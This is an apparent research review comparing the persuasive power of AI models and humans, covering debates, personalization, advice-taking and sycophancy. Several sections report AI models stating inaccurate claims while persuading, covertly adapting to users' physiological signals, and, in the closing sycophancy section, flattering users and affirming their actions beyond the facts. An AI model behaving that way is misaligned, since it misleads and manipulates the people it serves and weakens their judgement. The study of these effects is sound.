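- When the persuader promoted the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human.

Claude helped quiz takers more when it was right and harmed them more when it was wrong. They were still misled even though they were paid for correct answers, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

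Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question of the quiz and shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points on the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues think people became warier once they had caught it promoting something they were sure was false. The human persuaders' results stayed level.

A second study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Quiz takers chose the answer DeepSeek argued for 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for humans, which is not a significant difference. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the first study's because the researchers reused the human results from that study instead of randomly assigning new participants to humans or DeepSeek.

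Liu and colleagues examined whether wording explained Claude's lead over people. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14, but length did not clearly account for the lead once the researchers considered other features of the text. Words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for part of it. A quiz taker who can't look up the answer may treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. But the researchers didn't vary the wording in an experiment, and DeepSeek used these words more often than Claude while persuading fewer people.

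### Winning a debate and changing an opinion

Belluzzo and colleagues found no such lead over skilled humans. They ran 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score.

Five people rated each debate, giving 500 verdicts, and 51.2% of those is 256. Chance could shift a percentage based on 500 independent verdicts by about four points either way, and these were not fully independent because several were on the same debate. The result is consistent with an even match, but also with a small advantage for either side.

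A rater can decide that one side argued better without adopting its view. Belluzzo and colleagues did find that raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had declared the winner, whether that side was a human or the model. But verdicts don't measure how far opinions move, so a model could win half its debates and still move people a long way when it talks to them directly.

The tasks also differ in who answers the model. In an Oxford-style debate, an experienced opponent can challenge a weak statistic in front of the raters. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only the participant could challenge one, and participants had usually done no research. Making many claims is therefore probably a bigger advantage in those experiments than in a debate.

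Llama scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence and convincingness. This fits the idea that models out-persuade people by supplying more information than people can, although Llama was also older than most of the models Hackenburg and colleagues used.

### Single messages and conversations

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans.

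They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. Their estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.02 is half a point and 0.093 is 2.3 points. By that conversion, the average lead in these studies was much smaller than any lead in the table above.

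However, the studies' results varied a great deal, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Models may therefore do better in some situations and humans in others, even if the average difference is zero.

The seven studies, among them the GPT-4 debate trial and the quiz experiment with Claude, include 12 comparisons between models and humans. In seven of these, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation. Five used an older model, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025, months before Hackenburg and colleagues began collecting data.

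Whether a model sends a single message or holds a conversation probably matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message from it, and that the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. These results don't show how models compare with people in each format, since people may also be more persuasive when they can reply.

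Hölbling and colleagues found no clear effect of format (conversation or single message) when they examined it alone. When they also accounted for topic and model, models did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis estimates six quantities from 12 comparisons, and they warn that it may be fitting noise. It also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

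The same meta-analysis suggests that models do better on health than on politics. But all four health comparisons used single messages rather than conversations, so they don't show whether a chatbot would out-persuade a nurse talking to a patient.

It is also unclear how much of the models' recent success is due to their being newer. Hackenburg and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best of the six, which suggests that some of it is. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 both date from late 2024, and only one of them had an overall lead in the quiz. The studies also gave models different instructions, and the experiment with speed limits suggests that a length limit as tight as the one in the GPT-4 trial could remove much of a newer model's lead too.

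### Speech and trust

All these experiments used text. Speech would remove much of the models' advantage in speed, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud. People may also be better at building rapport by voice or in person. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but note that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in earlier research on political messages.

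Recent experiments with spoken conversation don't settle the question because they had no human persuaders. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that a model changed opinions by voice more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part in that test. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a model about feminism. The model almost always flattered or accommodated the person, but this was not associated with changes of opinion.

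*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment in which a Chinese lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers. By the fifth day, the AI callers had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. Human callers then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed further over the next 11 months.

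The AI callers date from around 2021, before ChatGPT, so their poor results are weak evidence of what a current model could do. They also called less often than the humans did. But Choi and colleagues found that borrowers made fewer promises to AI callers and were less likely to keep those they did make. The researchers suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. If so, better technology might not close the whole gap, at least when people know they are talking to an AI.

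Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the models' lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. None of the human persuaders in their experiments was a participant's own doctor, teacher or friend.

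## Does personal data make a model more persuasive?

The GPT-4 debate trial was too small to show whether six facts about a person help a model persuade them. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and their colleagues ran a much larger test, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They found that personal data made models more persuasive, but by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Training and instructions that led a model to state more facts made a bigger difference.

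### Three ways to use personal data

The researchers ran three debate experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The 19 models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The study's total of 76,977 participants is the sum of the three samples, so anyone who took part in more than one experiment is counted more than once.

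The researchers tried three methods of personalization:

1. Facts in the prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before it replies. The researchers added the participant's first rating and the participant's own explanation of it.
2. Further training. The researchers trained models on earlier conversations that had been especially persuasive. About half of these came with personal information, so that a model could learn how to use it. The information included the rating and explanation, along with age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person.
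3. A reward model, which is a second model that predicts how far each possible reply will move the person's opinion. The main model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. In about half of the conversations, the reward model also received the personal information.

Suppose a nurse opposes a higher pension age because her back already hurts. The first method gives the model this information before it writes a reply. With the third, the reward model might select a reply about exemptions for physical jobs over one about public finances.

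On average, personal data added 0.43 points to a conversation's effect. No single method added more than one point in any experiment. The table compares this with the other things the researchers varied.

| Change | Added effect (points) | 95% interval or P value |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods combined | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
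| Reward model, added to two open Llama models | 2.32 | P below 0.001 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.63 | P = 0.003 |
| Instruction to argue with information, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | P below 0.001 |

Conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and personal data made them about 5% more effective. Training on persuasive conversations without a reward model did no better, adding a statistically insignificant 0.26 points.

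The figure for computing power is less certain than its interval suggests. It comes from a line fitted through models of very different sizes. Among models that companies had trained for public use, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Size also seems to matter less as models grow, at least for single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared messages from 24 models in an experiment with nearly 26,000 Americans, reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, were about as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. Larger models may have done better mainly because they stayed on topic and wrote coherently, which the best models already do every time.

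Personal data might add so little in a conversation because the models without it could still read what the participant wrote. If the nurse mentions her back in her first message, a model with no data on her can take that into account in its reply. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing something about a person in advance, not the full value of adapting to them.

### Does the number of facts matter more?

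The researchers attribute their results to information density. They gave each model one of eight instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or listen carefully before arguing. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and careful listening did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

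The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Instructions that produced more claims also made the conversations more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all the versions they tested, differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect. Among models that companies had trained themselves, the share was 75%.

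As in the experiments with debaters, nobody randomly varied the number of claims, so this doesn't establish that the claims themselves did the persuading. The reward model is a useful check. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 points each would be worth:

1.15 × 0.30 = 0.35 points

The actual gain was 2.32 points. Most of it must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as which claims the model chose or how it worded them.

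In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of facts more directly by taking them away. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why, and discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Participants were assigned to one version or the other at random, so this is good evidence that facts and arguments produced most of the effect.

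It is weaker evidence that more facts are better. In another version, the model kept its replies short, which halved their length and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, the effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller. Instead, belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the long replies. After adjusting for starting beliefs, short replies lowered belief by 2.7 points more than long ones, with an interval from −1.5 to +6.9. Only 137 people had the short version, and Costello and colleagues warn that comparisons of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. Still, the *Science* study's rate doesn't seem to apply here.

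A few facts that answer a person's own reasons may persuade as well as a long list. In these conversations, the model responded to the particular theory the participant had described, which is also a kind of personalization, although most studies would not call it that. Costello and colleagues didn't test a version in which the model ignored the participant's reasons and recited general evidence, so we can't tell how much this personalization mattered.

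Among human persuaders, too, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the retitled paper on debaters and canvassers. But they may simply have been better prepared.

Newer models probably state more facts without special training. Given the same instructions to persuade, the chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 for the chatbot in the *Science* study. The researchers think the newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, but they didn't test the old and new models side by side.

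However, more facts may not lead to more action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight strategies and found no clear relationship between how much each changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour (r = 0.18, P = 0.68), though eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### The accuracy cost

In the *Science* study, a model with access to web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample, and their scores were close to the model's.

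Models were less accurate when instructed to supply more information. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version but about 13 percentage points less accurate overall.

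The researchers then used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive features. These moved opinions by 15.9 points. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. In round numbers:

- Most persuasive conversations: 22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6 inaccurate claims
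- Average conversation: 5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9 inaccurate claims

So a person in one of the most persuasive conversations heard about seven times as many false or misleading claims.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. That test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found that, for a given total number of claims, versions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones. If false claims work about as well as true ones, people can't judge a model's accuracy by how convincing they find it.

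When the researchers followed up after one month, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained. That figure is for its conversations in general, not for the added effect of personal data. If the 0.43 points added by personal data faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points would be left.

### Messages matched to personality

Earlier experiments with short messages were more favourable to personalization. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits. GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted participants were on a personality test, the more they tended to prefer the first. Over seven studies with 1,788 people,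 the researchers tested 33 such effects, of which 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

Most of these tests compared a matched message with a mismatched one. An extravert who prefers the extraverted advertisement may like it more than an ordinary one, or may just dislike the mismatched one, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Only their last study included generic advertisements. People who saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. For Nike sneakers, the difference was not significant.

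Personalization also had less effect on how much people would pay or donate than on how persuasive they rated a message. In the only preregistered study, each participant saw one iPhone advertisement and one speech about climate change. Participants rated personalized messages as more persuasive, but it was not clear that these messages made them willing to pay or donate more.

In one of the tests, ChatGPT wrote a message about exercise for people who focus on what they hope to achieve and another for people who focus on avoiding harm. Matching the message to the person's focus had a small effect that was not significant (0.12 standard deviations, interval −0.03 to 0.27). Participants only compared the messages, so even a clear result would not have shown that anyone exercised more.

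### Donation appeals with the right and wrong profile

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, separated the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short posts that appeared to come from cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

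Participants saw three posts from each of these sources: one generic, one aimed at people of their own age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one aimed at a very different group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

In the first experiment, personalized posts had no significant advantage over generic ones, and posts with the wrong profile brought in less money. In the second, the average personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus, the average generic post 11.1% and the average post with the wrong profile 11.0%. Personalization therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per post. Posts with the wrong profile raised almost as much for the charities as generic posts, but led to fewer likes.

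It isn't clear why the two experiments had different results. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts in both but replaced the human writers. The new writers aimed their personalized posts at people like themselves and could win $10 for writing one of the best. These changes may have made the human posts fit their readers better. But the effect of personalization did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the different results could also be due to chance.

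Incorrect personal data hurt the AI's posts more than the human ones. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's generic and personalized posts almost equally, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, but posts written from a wrong profile scored 4.55. For human posts, the profile made no clear difference to these scores. Perhaps GPT-4.5 tailored its posts more heavily, which would make errors in the profile easier to notice.

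### Heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model becomes more persuasive when it receives signals such as heart rate and pupil size, which people control much less than what they tell a chatbot. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded both signals. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held on subjects such as education and the cost of living.

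In two of the conversations, the software passed the readings to the model with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the readings. Participants did not learn until after their second conversation that the model could use the readings.

Before they knew about the signals, participants rated the model's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions also moved 0.57 points further toward the model's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07. People moved toward the model in 53% of conversations with the signals, about twice the 26% without them. Wei and colleagues report this difference as 3.20 times the odds.

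After disclosure, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. The effect on opinions showed no clear change, but with 24 participants, the study could easily have missed one. The conversations after disclosure also always came last, so participants may have been tired or used to the task.

A bigger problem is that the model with the signals was also told to adapt its tone, while the model without them was not. Sending the model someone else's pulse, with the same instruction, would have shown whether the person's own signals mattered. In a preliminary test, four judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly every reply when the model had both the signals and the instruction, but in only 15% of their judgements when it had the instruction alone. The signals therefore changed what the model wrote, though it may not have read anyone's emotions correctly.

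The signals also made the model more assertive. About 68% of its replies contained a question with the signals, compared with 92% without them. People may have responded to the firmer style, which a model could adopt without any sensors.

### Why the results differ

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict because experiments use personal information in different ways. It draws on an older distinction between three kinds of tailoring. A message can signal that it is meant for the reader, which may get their attention. It can also tell readers something about themselves, such as how their activity compares with a target, or address the beliefs and obstacles their decision depends on. A model given someone's age and politics might do any of these, and most of the experiments above did not specify which.

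The information also has to be relevant to the topic. Knowing that someone is 42 and employed is little help in changing their mind about school uniforms. Knowing that they like meeting new people is more useful for selling them a weekend in Rome, because the advertisement can describe bars instead of museums. Matz and colleagues suggest that advertisements for a trip can be tailored in more ways than advertisements for a shoe.

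The studies also differ in how good the message was without personal data. Matz and colleagues' generic advertisement came from a one-line request, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the *Science* study, the generic version was a nine-minute conversation in which the model could answer whatever the participant said. Results can be misleading when there is no generic version for comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* describes three political experiments in which personalization looked like the most effective strategy, until a fourth experiment added people who had received no personalized answers.

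People's ratings of how persuasive a message was can also overstate its effect or miss it, so they are a poor substitute for measuring opinions or behaviour. In the advertising studies, ratings changed more than willingness to pay. In the second charity experiment, personalized posts brought in more money overall, yet readers rated the AI's personalized posts no higher than its generic ones. Wei and colleagues interviewed a participant who found the model's points "quite valid" but kept the same opinion.

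Finally, small experiments can't detect an effect as small as the one in the *Science* study. Its interval implies a standard error of about 0.11 points, so the estimate of 0.43 is about four standard errors from zero. An experiment has an 80% chance of a significant result when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the researchers could have managed with about half their data:

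(2.8 ÷ 4.0)² = 0.49

That is still tens of thousands of conversations. A study of a few hundred people will usually find either no effect or, by chance, one that looks much larger than it is. This may explain some but not all of the disagreement, since the true effect of personal data could be larger in other settings.

### Memory and health records

The personal data in most of these experiments would fit on a single page, but consumer chatbots can hold far more. As Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you*, assistants such as Gemini and ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, what users have entered about themselves and data from other apps. Some can also hold health records.

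A long memory could help a model persuade someone in ways that six demographic facts can't, because it might include which arguments the person accepted last month, what frightens them and when they tend to give in. None of the persuasion experiments above gave a model anything like this. The closest test is Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice. Access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes in that trial, but the model was not arguing for a fixed position.

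Health records raise another difficulty because they can change which advice is right. If a woman asks about lifting weights and her record shows brittle bones, a good adviser would recommend different exercises. She might then be more likely to follow the advice simply because it suits her better. A model could also use the diagnosis to frighten her into buying something. Researchers who measured only whether she complied would count both cases as successful personalization.

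To find out what such data add, researchers would have to give the same model a person's records in a random subset of conversations, then check both what people did and whether the advice was sound. The 0.43 points from the *Science* study don't answer this question because that study dealt with political opinions. The model's position was fixed in advance, so personal data could affect only how it argued.

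Stored data can also be wrong, as the charity posts deliberately were. Personality changes slowly. When Matz and colleagues retested people after six to nine months, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.88 on average. But an injury or a prescription can change in a day, so a chatbot that relies on last year's record may tailor its advice to a condition the person no longer has.

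## How does asking for advice differ from debating?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told the model what to argue for. When a person asks for advice on a decision, the model usually has no position until it is asked. Suppose a woman who plans to run 20 km a week asks a chatbot how far she should run to prepare for a half-marathon. She isn't committed to 20 km the way people are to their views on the death penalty. But she will have to do the running, and she has information about her knees and her working hours that the chatbot lacks.

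### The two settings compared

The last column of this table gives the effect each difference would probably have on a model's influence. These are expectations, not findings.

| | Debate setting | Advice setting | Influence in the advice setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The experimenter, who gives the model a side | The person asking | Weaker, because the model has no fixed position to push |
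| Does the person defend a side? | Often | Usually not, though many have a plan in mind | Stronger |
| Does the person want to be influenced? | Not especially | Yes, at least enough to ask | Stronger |
| Who knows the relevant facts? | Mostly the model | The model knows general facts and the person knows their own situation | Weaker |
| What is at stake? | Usually very little | Time, money, health or a career | Probably weaker |
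| Does anyone argue back? | The participant, and sometimes a skilled opponent | Often nobody | Stronger |

People may move towards a position they argue for, as in the GPT-4 trial. The runner has not written a case for 20 km, so the chatbot has less to overcome.

Asking for advice also differs from debating because the user may have the most important information. A chatbot can be as fluent about training plans as about British policy, but if the runner's Achilles tendon hurts after 25 km, that may matter more than all the chatbot's information, and she can reject a plan that ignores it.

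Higher stakes could make people either more or less likely to follow advice, since those with more to lose may check it more carefully or look harder for someone to rely on. Following advice can also take time after the conversation ends. Running an extra 20 km a week takes about two hours at an ordinary pace, whereas moving a slider from 40 to 53 takes a second.

### Weight on advice

Psychologists have studied advice-taking for decades, mostly with numerical questions such as the distance between two cities. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The usual measure is weight on advice, which is how far the person moves as a share of the gap between their first choice and the advice:

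weight on advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (advice − first choice)

If the runner plans 20 km a week, the chatbot advises 40 and she settles on 30, the calculation is:

(30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If the advice annoyed her so much that she cut her plan to 15 km, the weight would be −0.25. Researchers often record negative values as 0, which hides cases where advice backfires.

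We can put debate results on roughly the same scale. Suppose someone rates a policy at 40 out of 100, a model argues for it, and the rating rises by 13 points, about the average effect of the models that competed against skilled persuaders. If we treat 100 as the "advice", the person moved 13 of the 60 points towards it, which gives a weight of about 0.22. The comparison is loose because nobody told the person that 100 was the right answer.

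The average weight people give to advice, like an average change of opinion, can combine very different responses. People often adopt advice completely or ignore it instead of compromising. Some decisions, such as whether to take a job in another city, don't allow a compromise.

The measure also doesn't show whether the advice was good. Doubling her weekly distance could injure the runner, in which case a weight of 0 would have been better for her. And if the chatbot approves of her 20 km, the advice equals her first choice and the formula divides by zero, so weight on advice can't measure the influence of an adviser who agrees with her.

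Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, used the measure with 118 students, who answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects and could revise their answers after seeing advice from a GPT model. They gave the advice about the same weight whether it was labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". Adding a written justification made no significant difference, and neither did whether the advice was correct. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a fake news article a human had written. The students relied more on GPT-4's advice than on advice from their peers.

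### Aversion to advice from machines

Much of the older research found that people avoid advice from computers even when it is better than a human's, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people tend to judge a machine's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a person. Aversion also depends on the stakes and on how subjective the task seems, so people may accept a machine's help with data analysis but not with dating.

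Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of experiments. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their responses varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. Zehnle and colleagues argue that this resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another large review, of more than 160 studies. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. For instance, they were happy for AI to forecast a product's sales but reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer. This would suggest that people dislike AI advice about their own lives, because such advice has to fit the person.

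But many of these studies asked about AI in the abstract or used numerical predictions. *Me vs. the machine?* points out that personal advice is less formulaic than forecasting share prices, and that language models can write it in a conversational, human-like way. Preferences also change when people read the answers. In research that Knowledge at Wharton describes, 72% of one group said they would not prefer a response from AI. The share was 53% among people who read the answers knowing which came from AI, and 46% among people who read them without labels.

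Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from the discussion site Reddit. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared replies to these requests without knowing who had written them. They ranked the replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the one that Reddit users had voted the best. The gap was wider when the raters considered long-term benefit, but they could only guess at that because nobody in the study tried the advice. The newer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on every measure except sycophancy.

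How much people say they trust an adviser can also differ from how much its advice influences them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice.

### Splitting a £97 prize

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern, in which people thought highly of a model's advice but their decisions didn't clearly change. The experiment is useful here because the model had no side to promote and the decision involved real money.

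The final sample was 572 people from Prolific, of whom about 150 served as human advisers. Everyone else entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The software randomly assigned them to discuss the decision in writing with GPT-5.5, discuss it with a human adviser, or decide alone. Both kinds of adviser received similar descriptions of the task and no instructions to raise or lower the donation. The researchers told participants truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or a model, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed afterwards that they had talked to a person. Excluding those who doubted it did not change the donation results.

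| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The two groups with advisers had stated a provisional amount before the conversation. Adjusting for that amount made the comparison between the model and the human advisers more precise, but still showed no clear difference.

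Participants nevertheless rated the model much higher. They gave it 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.35 for the human advisers, found its advice more convincing, and said it had changed their minds slightly more. The model wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation. Those features would probably have made it more persuasive in a debate.

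The null result is weaker than the claim in the paper's title that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. The reported tests imply that donations were £4.60 lower with the model's advice than with no advice, with an interval from about £10.30 lower to £1.10 higher. The model could therefore have reduced donations by a third or had no effect.

Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the comparison between the model and no advice, the results were 2.4 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one, which is weak evidence. For the comparison between the model and human advisers, the factor was 5.2, which is moderate evidence. Both factors depend on an assumption about how large a real effect would be.

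Each person also had less than £97 at stake. If the lottery had one winner among the roughly 420 people who made a decision, each person's chance of the prize was worth about 23p on average. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.5 compares with a financial adviser or a friend.

### How the model adapted to the person

When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it named an amount 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged only £36.70. Human advisers who named an amount suggested £35.90 on average.

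Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the people it was advising. That would help explain why donations didn't rise, since people heard a recommendation close to what another participant would have told them. It also means that a model's answer to a single question can be a poor guide to the advice it will give in conversation. In a debate experiment, the instructions would have kept the model arguing for its side whatever the participant said.

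Models can shift financial decisions when they have a side. In the fundraising experiment, Claude raised donations when instructed to. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. These results suggest that the average donation hardly moved in the lottery experiment more because the model had no fixed position than because money was involved.

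### Sycophancy

An average can also stay the same while an adviser influences many people. Suppose one person leans towards donating £10 and another towards £50, and the adviser tells both that their instinct is right. If they then give £5 and £55, the average is still £30, but both have moved further in the direction they already favoured.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or reassure the user beyond what the facts support. In the lottery experiment, an automatic classifier found that the model affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, either openly or by building its advice on the person's plan, compared with 47% for human advisers. The model never challenged anyone outright, and the humans did so 3% of the time. People also saw advisers who agreed with them, model or human, as less manipulative.

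Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments on the effects of sycophancy, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models three sets of personal questions and statements. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

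Across the tests, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". For general requests for advice, the human rate was 39%, and the models' rate was higher by 48%. The article describes the 48% as a difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points and a rate of about 87% for the models. A relative increase would put their rate at only 58%. The percentages exclude replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved, and a typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 885 of the 3,027 general requests.

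Maier and colleagues raise the objection that Reddit users may be harsher than the people someone would normally ask. Their own experiment partly answers it, because the model was more agreeable than human advisers who talked directly to the person. Cheng and colleagues report similar results with judgements from paid online workers.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans recall a real conflict and discuss it with a model over eight turns. The software assigned each person to either a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions, or one that disapproved. People who talked to the sycophantic version later rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did (interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were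 more inclined to use it again.

Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts and found larger effects. In one, the half of participants who believed a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who believed it came from an AI, but its effect on their judgement was no different. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% admitted fault or apologised after the disapproving reply and 50% after the sycophantic one.

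These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral group or a group that talked to nobody, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the sycophantic model making people more sure of themselves and how much came from the other model making them less sure. The main results also concern intentions and don't show whether anyone later apologised.

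A sycophantic reply is likely to be most harmful when the person's first plan is bad. If a runner wants to train through a sharp pain in her shin, a chatbot that praises her determination could contribute to an injury without changing her mind. Debate experiments are not designed to detect this kind of harm, because they measure how far people move towards a position the researchers chose.

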